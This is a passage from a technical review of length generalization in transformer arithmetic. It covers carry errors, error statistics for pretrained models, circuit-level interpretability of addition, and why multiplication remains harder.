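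They also counted the wrong digits in each wrong answer to a 100-digit sum. Leaving out the two FIRE runs with near-zero accuracy, more than 90% of wrong answers had just one wrong digit. (This is a count of wrong digits; the wrong digit need not differ from the right one by one.) If λ is the average number of wrong digits per sum and errors are independent, the share of wrong answers with a single error should be:

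λ / (e^λ − 1), where e is here the base of natural logarithms

That gives 99% for a run with 98% exact match, 90% for a run with 81%, and 69% for a run with 50%. So either most of the wrong answers came from fairly accurate runs, or the errors were not independent. A run that makes errors at only one digit position, for example, could fail on half of all sums and never get more than one digit wrong.

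Averaged over the ten runs, errors were spread across all positions, but individual checkpoints tended to make errors at particular positions. The average would also be flat if each run made its errors at a different position, so it is not enough to support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that FIRE models make no systematic errors.

With the other position encodings, the errors were clearly systematic. Those models failed to identify where the addition started or ended and stopped too early, which are errors in finding positions rather than in carrying.

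The conclusion about carrying is also in tension with another of the paper's explanations. In standard format, FIRE's accuracy declined beyond 60 digits, and Zhou and colleagues thought this was probably because the model could no longer handle carry propagation. Digit order could reconcile the two claims. The error analysis presumably used reversed format, the paper's default, in which a carry requires only the previous column.

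The test sums were random, so long carry chains were hardly more common per column at 100 digits than at 60. A model that could look only three columns ahead would score about 97.5% at 60 digits and 95.7% at 100, with no abrupt change at 60. Carries could explain a decline that starts at 60 digits only if the model got worse at following them as sums got longer. The model may instead have begun to read the wrong columns.

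### Tests built around long carries

Digit order makes a large difference when researchers construct sums with long carry chains, as it did in the RASP-L experiments. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models started with sums of up to 10 digits and then trained on their own answers to longer ones, up to 19 digits. The test set had at least 500 sums for each maximum chain length. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout in reversed format, but fell to 80% in standard format on sums with 20 cascading carries.

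A striking case of a failure that random tests missed comes from the Neural GPU, an older and different kind of network. It applies the same convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring positions, as many times as the input has symbols. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found the results so sensitive to the seed that they measured success rates. They trained about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks and counted the runs with more than 99% accuracy on inputs much longer than those in training. The success rate was 41% for the smallest networks and 53% for two larger sizes, although nearly all the larger networks had learned their training data.

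Their addition models solved more than 99% of long random sums but failed on long carries. In decimal addition, most stopped working reliably when a carry had to travel more than six digits. Price and colleagues then trained 1,121 seeds and recorded the carry length at which each model's error rate passed 50%. The results were bimodal:

- 94% of the models had a threshold of 7 to 9 digits;
- 5.5% had a threshold of at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112.

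A model that fails whenever a carry passes through seven further columns would get about one random 100-digit sum in 240,000 wrong. Testing it on the usual 1,000 sums per length would almost certainly not reveal the problem. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the training length. Models trained on 20-digit numbers could usually carry through 20 digits but not 30.

The networks also failed on some simple problems. One multiplication model made errors on fewer than 1% of random 100-digit problems, yet models of this kind could fail on 2 × 2 when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One randomly chosen model got 38 of the 100 pairs of zero-padded single digits wrong. Models trained from different seeds failed on different pairs, so Price and colleagues noted that averaging several models could remove these errors. But all the models failed consistently on problems with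 long carries.

### A failure in stages

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, analyzed the step from two-digit to three-digit addition. Tiny transformers were trained from scratch on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in standard format with leading zeros, as in `49+07=056`. These sums cover all 200 cases of the column rule, so failures on three-digit sums can't be due to a missing case.

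Random held-out sums are a poor test of whether a model carries correctly. A lookup table of column rules, built from a random 80% of the two-digit sums, solves the remaining 20% perfectly. When Shintani instead held out the sums with sustained carry chains, the same method solved none of them.

Shintani identified four stages of failure by adding training examples aimed at one problem and seeing what still went wrong:

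| Stage | What goes wrong | Exact match without the targeted examples | Exact match with them | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Familiar sums in three-digit form, such as `049+007=0056` | 0.08% | 44.3% | 5 |
| Carry flag | The hundreds digit only signals a carry | 0.02% | 4.5% | 5 |
| Recombination | Wrong lower digits follow correct upper ones | 41.6% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Tens digit | The tens digit is too low or too high | 66.4% | 82.2% | 10 |

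The carry-flag and recombination rows use the same kind of test sum, with a carry into the hundreds. But every row compares different models, so the scores don't form a single series. From the second row on, the comparison models received the same amount of extra data, with less or none of the targeted content.

Models with learned absolute positions solved 92% of the sums in two-digit form but almost none of the same sums when written with an extra leading zero. Four other position schemes, including one with no position encoding, did no better, and only training on both layouts helped.

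The carry-flag failure arises because, in sums of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is just the carry from the tens, so it is always 0 or 1. The models learned this and kept treating the hundreds digit as a yes-or-no signal when the numbers got longer. Targeted examples made the models prefer the true digit over this signal, but the same number of duplicated examples did not.

This repair left most answers wrong. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the top two digits were now right 69% of the time, but the lower two were also right in only 5% of those cases. After that, practising the upper digits alone barely helped, practising the lower digits alone helped somewhat, and practising the lower digits together with the correct upper ones helped most. The ranking was the same in a larger, two-layer model, with a clear advantage in all five pairs of seeds.

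In that larger model, 95% to 97% of the wrong answers with correct upper digits had an error only in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Misjudged carries into the tens column could cause this. If the column adds to 9, a false carry turns the correct 9 into a 0. If it adds to 10 only because of an incoming carry, missing that carry turns the correct 0 into a 9. The final targeted examples improved the hardest test in nine of ten paired seeds.

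The order of the stages partly reflects the order of the repairs. After the first repair, the models have trained on three-digit layouts, so the later stages no longer show pure extrapolation from two digits. The original training sums all had the same length, which encourages rules tied to position. Even so, Shintani's results show that failure at three digits can involve several separate faults, most of which have little to do with knowing the column rule.

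### Carrying and alignment errors in pretrained models

Large pretrained models make errors of both kinds, in matching digits and in carrying. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models from 2024 and 2025 a total of 10,000 random sums with 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. They sorted most of the errors into two classes:

- In a misalignment, at least the first six digits match the result of adding the operands with one of them shifted by up to ten places.
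- In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or it is one too low and that column totals 10.

Misalignments and close carries together accounted for 92.4% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of the other two models' errors were misalignments. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits.

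The condition on the neighbouring column matters because an off-by-one digit isn't always caused by a missed carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of multiplication, notes that if a network represents digits as points on a circle, a small error in the angle also produces an off-by-one digit.

Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors largely fit a model in which each close carry fails independently with probability p. Under this model, a sum with m close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. About 19% of columns in random sums total 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 places where such an error can occur.

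For whole answers, Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the independent formula because it fits their data poorly. They propose that small errors in attention build up over the input, and that the answer goes wrong once the largest accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the output can go wrong. For q = 2 and a problem of length c, it reduces to:

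accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

A model with 98% accuracy at 100 digits would then fall to 62% at 200 digits and 4% at 1,000. If its errors were independent, it would score 96% and 82% at those lengths.

The formula fitted plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fitted again when the prompt forced Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods at different lengths. The two accounts can both be partly right, since close carries may fail independently while a misalignment ruins many digits at once.

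A pretrained model that writes out its steps can solve sums with long carry chains more reliably than some sums without them. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), all three versions tested solved 96.8% to 100% of sums in which a carry ran through every digit, but only 65.6% to 73.8% of sums whose digits suggested a carry but formed no long chain. This fits the close-carry errors, where the difficulty is deciding whether there is a carry.

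### Whether a single error shows that the rule is missing

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) argues that addition is a rule without exceptions, so any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has learned a statistical pattern instead of the rule. By that standard, even the best 100-digit model has not learned to add.

Wei's own model shows that perfect scores are possible. It is a cellular automaton (a row of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours) with 99 trainable parameters. After training on 16-bit binary sums, it solved every test sum at lengths up to a million bits, including 111…1 + 1, where the carry crosses the whole number. It rounds each cell to a discrete symbol after every update, so small numerical errors can't build up. But Wei trained it on the individual update steps and designed it to apply the same local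 rule to every cell, while a transformer trained on finished sums has to learn both the steps and the use of one rule throughout.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, also count anything short of 100% accuracy as a reasoning error, but diagnose it differently. Their task requires a model to remember one bit. Each string is a series of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read back the last one written. Carrying has the same structure. A column whose digits add to 10 or more sets the carry to 1, a column that adds to 8 or less sets it to 0, and a column that adds to 9 leaves it unchanged.

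A two-layer transformer can in principle solve the task perfectly. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers of various designs, which could appear perfect on ordinary test strings. But on strings of the same length with unusually many or few "ignore" instructions, they made scattered errors, at rates that varied considerably between seeds. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a memory at each step, made no errors in any of 100 runs. Training the transformers on these rare strings was by far the most effective remedy, and 6 of 25 such runs showed no errors.

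One possible cause is that softmax attention spreads out over long inputs. If the correct token's score is 8 higher than every other token's, it receives 85% of the attention among 512 tokens but only 37% among 5,120. Training the models to use sharper attention cut errors about tenfold, but some then attended sharply to the wrong "write" instruction. So a model can have roughly the right lookup mechanism and still not apply it reliably.

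Wei is right that a model with errors does not compute exactly the addition function. Under greedy decoding it will repeat the same errors on the same inputs, apart from rounding effects, so the errors are "sporadic" only in that they are scattered across inputs. But a model that makes such errors can still have learned more than a pattern confined to its training distribution. Such a pattern would be unlikely to get 4,999 of every 5,000 digits right at two and a half times the training length.

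Still, Zhou and colleagues only suggest that attention glitches cause the errors in addition, and nobody has shown it. The shortcut with a limited view of carries would produce equally scattered errors on random sums. Besides testing long chains, researchers could compare the errors of several successful runs. If each run errs on different digits, a majority vote of three runs, each with one error in 5,000 digits, would leave about one error in eight million. Errors from a shortcut that all the runs share would survive the vote. The Neural GPU's long-carry failures, for example, persisted across seeds. Identifying the procedure itself would require examining the models' internal computations.

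## What the internal computations of addition models show

Researchers have looked inside small transformers trained from scratch on sums and large pretrained models that learned to add from general text. In both, they try to find the circuit, the part of the network that performs the task. A circuit consists of attention heads and MLPs, the feed-forward networks that follow attention in each layer and process each token's vector separately. The individual units of an MLP are called neurons.

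### Reading a carry and changing one

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a quantity such as a carry from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain enough information to work out the carry, but the model may never use it. The probe may even be computing the carry itself, because a linear classifier can check whether two digits add to at least 10 if the vectors contain both. With random digits, a probe can predict the carry with 75% accuracy from just one of the two.

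To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers have to change that information. One way is ablation, such as replacing a component's output with an average. A more specific method is activation patching, in which they run the model on two sums and copy an internal vector from one run into the other. For example, 342 + 613 = 955 has no carry into the tens column, but 348 + 613 = 961 does. If a patch from the second run transfers only the carry, the first answer should become 965. An answer of 961 would mean that the patch also transferred the units digit.

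Both methods alter the computation, so a change in the answer shows that the model was using what they altered. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because another component may hold the same information.

### A one-layer model that checks two columns

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on five-digit sums in standard format, with one token per digit. According to their analysis, the model computes a digit in the middle of the answer as follows:

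1. One head finds the two digits in that column and supplies their sum modulo 10, which they call base addition.
2. A second head determines whether the next column to the right adds to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
3. A third head determines whether the column after that adds to 10 or more.
4. The MLP looks up the answer digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations.

Ablation supports the first step. Disabling the base-addition head raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. The last step was not tested experimentally.

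This model can follow a carry through only one further column, a limit that tests on random sums tend to miss. It can solve 45 + 55 = 100 but not 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry passes through two further columns. By the formula for carry chains given earlier, 1.35% of random five-digit sums contain a carry that passes through at least two further columns. A later reproduction of the model got 12,621 of a million test sums wrong, or 1.26%. If those test sums were random, the circuit's limit accounts for nearly the whole error rate.

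Quirke and Barez also trained a second model with a different seed, a different optimizer and a slightly different answer format. Using ablation, they found the same subtasks, and the model failed on the same chains, so they concluded that both models use essentially the same algorithm.

### A third state for the carry

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) studied models that do handle long carry chains. They trained 46 models: 16 on addition, 7 on subtraction and 23 on both. Each model was trained on numbers of a single length, between 5 and 15 digits, and nearly all had two or more layers. About 60% of the training examples came from rare, difficult types, such as sums with long carry chains.

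These models also write answers in standard format. In the algorithm that Quirke and colleagues derived from the trained models, each column starts in one of three states. It is 1 if its digits add to 10 or more, 0 if they add to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, if they add to 9. The units column is never uncertain, because no carry enters it. To combine a column with the one to its right, the rule is:

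- if the left column is 0 or 1, keep that state;
- if the left column is U, take the state of the right column.

For 3462 + 1539 = 5001, this gives:

| Column | Digits | Sum modulo 10 | State | Resolved carry to the next column | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 3 and 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4 and 5 | 9 | U | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 6 and 3 | 9 | U | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 2 and 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

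The rule amounts to finding the nearest column to the right that doesn't add to 9. It gives the same result however the columns are grouped, so the model can start combining states from the left, before it reaches the units.

Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million test questions. These 29 include 13 of the 16 addition-only models, which add numbers of 5 to 13 digits. In all 27 accurate models that can add, an automated search found components for every required subtask, in an order that the algorithm allows. The attention heads that perform each subtask differed between models, and some models also computed a simple carry that the algorithm doesn't need.

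Quirke and colleagues then tested whether the components they had found could do addition on their own. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 nodes (each a head or MLP at one token position) and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy, compared with none when they kept a random set of 48 nodes. In a harsher test, they replaced the other nodes' outputs with values from different sums, and the model with the selected nodes retained 62%.

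Activation patching experiments covered four models, two trained on addition and two on both operations. Changing only the deciding carry changed exactly the answer digit that the algorithm predicts, and control patches did not. No single node was necessary, because several delivered the same carry. The experiments don't establish that any particular head selects the deciding column, which is the step that has to reach further as chains get longer.

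### How much the shared circuit says about seeds

The 27 accurate models are weaker evidence about seeds than you might expect from their number. The addition-only models use only three seeds, and most lengths have just one model, so a change of seed usually comes with a change of length. Only one pair, two six-digit models, has different seeds but the same length, architecture and number of training steps. Neither model made an error in a million sums, though one used 28 attention nodes and the other used 35.

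Quirke and colleagues conclude that addition models are not sensitive to the seed, but they base this on the range of final training losses. Zhou and colleagues' FIRE runs also had nearly identical losses but extrapolated very differently.

Using the same training settings doesn't guarantee the same accuracy, even at the training length. Two six-digit subtraction models with the same listed settings but different seeds made 2 and 3,889 errors per million.

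### Pretrained models and numbers that fit in one token

The best-known studies of addition in pretrained models use numbers small enough to be single tokens. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used operands and answers of up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B. It also studied Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all without arithmetic fine-tuning.

In the circuit located by patching, a few attention heads copy information about the operands and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the middle and late layers then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, are enough to produce the answer. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first operand or a result between 150 and 180, and some directly raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158,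 and together they make it the most likely answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call the way language models do arithmetic a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91% of the important neurons to a recognizable type of pattern. Disabling the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. When they chose which neurons to disable separately for each problem, disabling 25 per layer brought Pythia's accuracy close to zero.

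On problems that Llama3-8B got wrong, the neurons whose heuristics matched the problem gave slightly less total support to the correct answer than on problems it got right. A shortage of heuristics wasn't the cause, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly computation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the vector for a number a lies on a generalized helix:

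helix(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]ᵀ

C is a matrix fitted to the model's vectors, and the periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the first term places it on a line.

To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles, as in the Clock solution for modular addition. For 47 + 38, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 252° and 288°. They add to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 169.2° and 136.8°, which add to 306°, the position of 85.

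Patching experiments support the idea that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's vector for the first number in a sum with the one from a different sum, the score of the different sum's answer rose by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in only the helix fit raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse on some other tasks, including integer division, where keeping only the nine main directions of variation worked better. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore acknowledge that number vectors have structure the helix doesn't capture.

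### Whether heuristics and the Clock are rival explanations

Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but they reach different conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use a robust algorithm and regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark say the models use the Clock algorithm.

Both studies may be describing the same mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that helices also describe the inputs to individual neurons. A neuron that takes input from the period-10 circle would respond to every tenth result, and one that takes input from the linear term would respond to large or small results. Nikankin and colleagues classify these kinds of patterns as heuristics. This interpretation is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the parts form one reliable procedure. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the two-digit sums, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B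 98.0%. The patching experiments in both studies used only problems that the model had answered correctly.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives a third account, based on circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Quirke and colleagues summarize the model's method of addition as a combination of lookup tables and estimates of magnitude. Such a combination can give an exact answer. For example, if a lookup table gives 5 as the last digit of 47 + 38 and an estimate puts the sum between 80 and 89, the sum must be 85.

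None of these mechanisms needs a separate carry. Adding the units of 47 and 38 produces a carry, but the period-100 circle or the magnitude estimate already accounts for it. This works because the whole answer is a single token. A circle that covered all 40-digit numbers would have to distinguish 10⁴⁰ positions, far more than a network's numerical precision allows. Models split long numbers into several tokens, so they need some way to pass a carry from one token to another.

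The single-token method may also change with length. GPT-J's number vectors jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. The small addition models above all have one token per digit, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that such models might lead to different conclusions from theirs.

### How far ahead a model checks for a carry

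When an answer in standard format spans several tokens, a model has to predict carries from columns it hasn't written yet. A model that checks only the next column or two has limited lookahead, like the one-layer model above. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* cites *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), by Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, as one of the papers that find no carry algorithm in pretrained models.

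Limited lookahead should cause more errors when there are more numbers to add. With two numbers, the outgoing carry is uncertain in only 10% of random columns. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so the outgoing carry is uncertain whenever the column total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens in 30% of random columns.

### Carries that probes can read but patches can't change

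*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested directly for carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model with versions available from successive stages of later training. The sums had two, four or six digits.

Probes applied to the last token of the prompt predicted the incoming carry with 71% accuracy after supervised fine-tuning and 74% after the final stage, reinforcement learning. Always choosing the more common value would have scored 57%. This is only modest evidence that the model has computed the carry, since knowing one digit from the neighbouring column is enough for about 75% accuracy on random sums. The study balanced its sums by number of carries, so the 75% figure is not exactly comparable with the probes' accuracy.

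Three kinds of intervention then failed to control the carry:

- Shifting a vector along the direction found by the probe did not make the answer with the opposite carry more likely than random shifts of the same size did.
- A method that learns which part of a vector to swap between two sums produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the earlier version and 12.5% for the final one.
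- Replacing the vectors of the eight tokens before the relevant calculation never produced the predicted answer, again in 64 pairs.

These were easy cases, because the changed carry should have affected only one digit. But the results don't rule out an internal carry, because it may be spread over many tokens and layers or stored in a form that these methods can't isolate.

The evidence that the model uses carries it has written down is stronger. The model wrote out its steps while the researcher blocked attention to selected parts of the text. Blocking the statement that applies a carry made little more difference than blocking a random statement. Blocking it together with the earlier statement that computes the carry disrupted the final version clearly more than blocking a random pair. Blocking both also affected other digits, so the disruption can't be due to the carry alone.

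The written steps can even lead the model to a wrong answer on problems it would otherwise get right. On ten problems, both versions answered correctly without written steps, but the earlier version had also produced a worked solution with a wrong result. When given that solution, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems, and the final version repeated it on seven.

The same paper argues that no previous work on pretrained models has found a representation that, when changed, corrects the output digit, updates the resulting carry and leaves the rest of the computation intact. It adds that most studies don't consider problems with carries. It also cites *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), by Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, where patching the mechanisms they had found didn't adjust the carries properly.

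The criticism is fair for carries between tokens but too strong for carries within a token. Adding two random two-digit numbers produces a carry from the units 45% of the time, and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested all such pairs. The criticism also doesn't apply to small models trained from scratch. Quirke and colleagues changed a carry in one and got the predicted digit, and patching has also transferred carries in a small multiplication model.

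### Whether anyone has dissected a model that extrapolates

Neither study of small addition circuits reports a test on numbers longer than those in training. Each model learned sums of one fixed length, whereas the models that reached 100 digits trained on every length from 1 to 40, in reversed format and with index hints. The studies of pretrained models that used single-token numbers can't test extrapolation to longer numbers. The three versions of Olmo were tested on sums of at most six digits and solved only 60% to 73% of the six-digit ones.

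The difference in format matters as much as the difference in length. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP can't express the general form of the search for a column that doesn't add to 9, so their theory gives no reason to expect that the standard-format circuit works at every length. Reversed format makes this search unnecessary, so a model that extrapolates may use a simpler mechanism than the one Quirke and colleagues found.

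The computation they map in a six-digit model also looks specific to that length. The model determines the state of the hundreds column at the token for the second number's tens digit, the state of the thousands column at the next token, and the state of the ten-thousands column two tokens after that. This order has no evident pattern that would extend to a seventh or eighth digit. The model could still contain a more general rule, and running the published models on longer numbers would be a first test.

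None of these circuit studies compares a seed that extrapolates on addition with one that fails. The sorting study made this comparison for its own task and found that the successful runs relied on a second attention layer. Without a similar comparison for addition, a circuit found in an accurate model can't explain why another run with the same in-distribution accuracy fails on long sums.

### Evidence for a carry algorithm that works at any length

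To show convincingly that a model has learned a general carry circuit, researchers would start with one that correctly solves sums much longer than those it was trained on, including sums with long carry chains. They would identify the circuit using only sums of trained lengths, then test the same heads and MLPs on longer sums without refitting anything. If the circuit is general, the same weights should handle carries in both the 8th and the 80th columns. Separate components for each position would suggest that the model had learned a set of rules that happens to cover the training range.

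Patching would also have to work across a chain of carries. In 342 + 653 = 995, the tens and hundreds columns both add to 9, so introducing a carry into the tens column should change the answer to 1005, changing three digits, counting the new leading 1. The same kind of patch should work through a run of such columns longer than any in training, and in several seeds that extrapolate. Researchers should also be able to show where it breaks down in seeds that don't.

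In reversed format, changing a written digit can test whether the model uses that digit to infer the next carry. In `743+586=2301`, the third column contains 3 and 6, which add to 9. The written digit is 0, so a carry must have come in and another must go out, which makes the final digit 1. If a researcher changes that 0 to a 9 before the model writes the last digit, a model that uses the written digit to infer the carry should write 0, while one that computes the carry from the operands alone should still write 1. Repeating the test far beyond the training length would show whether the model still uses the same local rule there.

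## Why multiplication remains harder than addition

Long multiplication, like addition, works column by column from the units and carries to the left. A column in addition has at most two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, while in multiplication the number of terms in a column and the size of the carry grow with the length of the numbers.

Number the digits from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the two operands. Column c collects every product of two digits whose positions add to c:

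S_c = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all i + j = c

Let γ_c be the carry coming in, which is 0 in the units column. Then:

output digit = (S_c + γ_c) mod 10

next carry = floor((S_c + γ_c) / 10)

For 87 × 96 the rule gives 8352:

| Column | Products | S_c | Carry in | Total | Output digit | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 8 × 6 + 7 × 9 | 111 | 4 | 115 | 5 | 11 |
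| Hundreds | 8 × 9 | 72 | 11 | 83 | 3 | 8 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Even here, one carry has two digits. Two N-digit numbers have N² products, with N of them in the fullest column. The largest possible carry is 9N − 1, which occurs when every digit is 9:

| Operand length | Products in total | Products in the fullest column | Largest column sum | Largest carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
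| 2 | 4 | 2 | 162 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 324 | 35 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 810 | 89 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 40 | 3,240 | 359 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 8,100 | 899 |

Longer numbers make the digits harder to match in both addition and multiplication, but in multiplication they also push the column sums out of distribution. Training on multiplication of numbers with up to 10 digits includes no carry above 89 and no column with more than 10 products. The column rule for addition has the same 200 cases at every length, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1.

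More steps would lower accuracy even if no single step got harder. A 100-digit multiplication involves 10,000 products. If each independently had the best addition model's error rate of about one in 5,000, only about 14% of the answers would be right.

Reversed format also helps less with multiplication than with addition. When adding, the model can work out the carry from the digit it just wrote. In multiplication, the column sum and the written digit determine the incoming carry only modulo 10. If a column sum is 111 and the written digit is 5, the carry into that column could have been 4, 14 or 24, and the carry out of it would then be 11, 12 or 13. The model has to go back to lower columns to decide between them.

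### Extending one operand

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that relative position encodings let models trained on 5-digit numbers add 15-digit ones, but the same encodings failed on multiplication. They then added 10 to 50 long examples to the training set, a method they call priming. With priming, models went from multiplying 5-digit by 3-digit numbers to multiplying 35-digit by 3-digit ones. This isn't strictly length generalization, because the training set now contains long problems, but it shows that a handful of them can be enough for a model to multiply longer numbers.

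The second operand stayed at three digits, which makes the task much more like addition. However long the first operand is, no column has more than three products and no carry exceeds 26. The same applies to a later result with position coupling, which gives digits of equal place value the same position number. Models trained to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by 2-digit numbers extrapolated to 100-digit first operands.

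### Writing out the procedure

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, claim the first extrapolation in both operands at once. Their models write out intermediate steps, called a scratchpad, before the answer. For 37 × 925 = 34225, the full string is:

`37*925=581+470+333=58100>52900>52243`

The first stage multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, starting from the units. This gives 185, 074 and 333, which the first stage writes with their digits reversed. The second stage shifts these into place and adds them one at a time, giving the running totals 185, 925 and 34225.

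Each token also has three position numbers. The first links each digit of the first operand to the matching digits of the partial products. The second links each digit of the second operand to its own partial product and running total. The third gives the place value of each digit after the shift.

The scratchpad format therefore supplies most of the procedure, including the order of the steps, which digits to combine, and the shifts. The model still has to learn to multiply two digits and add a carry of 0 to 8 (900 cases), to add two digits and a carry (200 cases), and to recognize when each stage ends. The scratchpad in effect gives multiplication the properties that make reversed addition manageable, because neither set of cases grows with length and the digit just written determines the carry.

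The models had 63 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 500,000 problems with up to 10 digits in each operand. On problems of up to 20 by 15 digits, median exact match was at least 78.55%. At 20 by 15 digits, the scratchpad and answer take up 869 tokens. If exact match requires all of them to be correct, as it does in the paper's experiments on adding many numbers, and errors are independent, a score of 78.55% corresponds to about one wrong token in 3,600.

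Cho and colleagues describe their models as extrapolating to roughly two to three times the training length on both tasks. For multiplication, accuracy is at least 78.55% up to twice the training length in one operand and one and a half times in the other.

The paper reports the median of four seeds and gives no spread for multiplication. With a median of 78.55%, at least two of the four runs must have reached that level, but a third could have scored as low as 57% and the fourth could have failed completely.

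Both the scratchpad and the matched positions were necessary. Models that used the scratchpad with NoPE or FIRE instead of matched positions had some success at 12 by 12 digits but extrapolated much less. Without the scratchpad, no encoding gave good results across the training range, although matched positions allowed a little extrapolation when one operand was short. Cho and colleagues report that another team, using a similar position scheme without a scratchpad, got near-perfect accuracy at trained lengths and almost zero beyond them. Cho and colleagues suspect that their own models did worse at trained lengths because of differences in the attention code.

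A scratchpad can also fail by leaving one step too large. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a model with about 10.6 million parameters rewrote 983 × 43 as (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and worked out the products separately. In the traces that the researchers inspected, it got the single-digit products and the zeros right. It then had to sum as many as nine numbers in one step, and it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. According to the paper, such a sum is too much for six layers to compute in a single pass. Replacing that step with running totals, as Cho and colleagues do, would test this explanation directly.

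*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) does show variation across five runs, but for a different kind of system, a tool-using Mamba model. Mamba is a state space model, which updates a fixed-size memory instead of attending to earlier tokens. Extrapolation on multiplication became more stable as the longest first operand in training increased from 5 digits to 10 and then 20.

### Why the middle digits are hard to learn

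Without a scratchpad, small transformers can fail to learn multiplication even at a single length. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer model from scratch on 80,800 products of two 4-digit numbers, in reversed format. Exact-match accuracy stayed at about 1%, and a 12-layer model did no better.

The model got about 81% of individual digits right, but almost every answer contained an error because the model never learned four of the middle digits. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly, and the third-lowest later. If every digit had been equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others, about 19% of answers would have been entirely correct.

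The output digit in column c depends on every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ c, because lower columns affect it through the carry. Bai and colleagues call these long-range dependencies. To test for them, they changed one operand digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit's score. In the ordinary model, the middle output digits did not respond properly to the lower operand digits.

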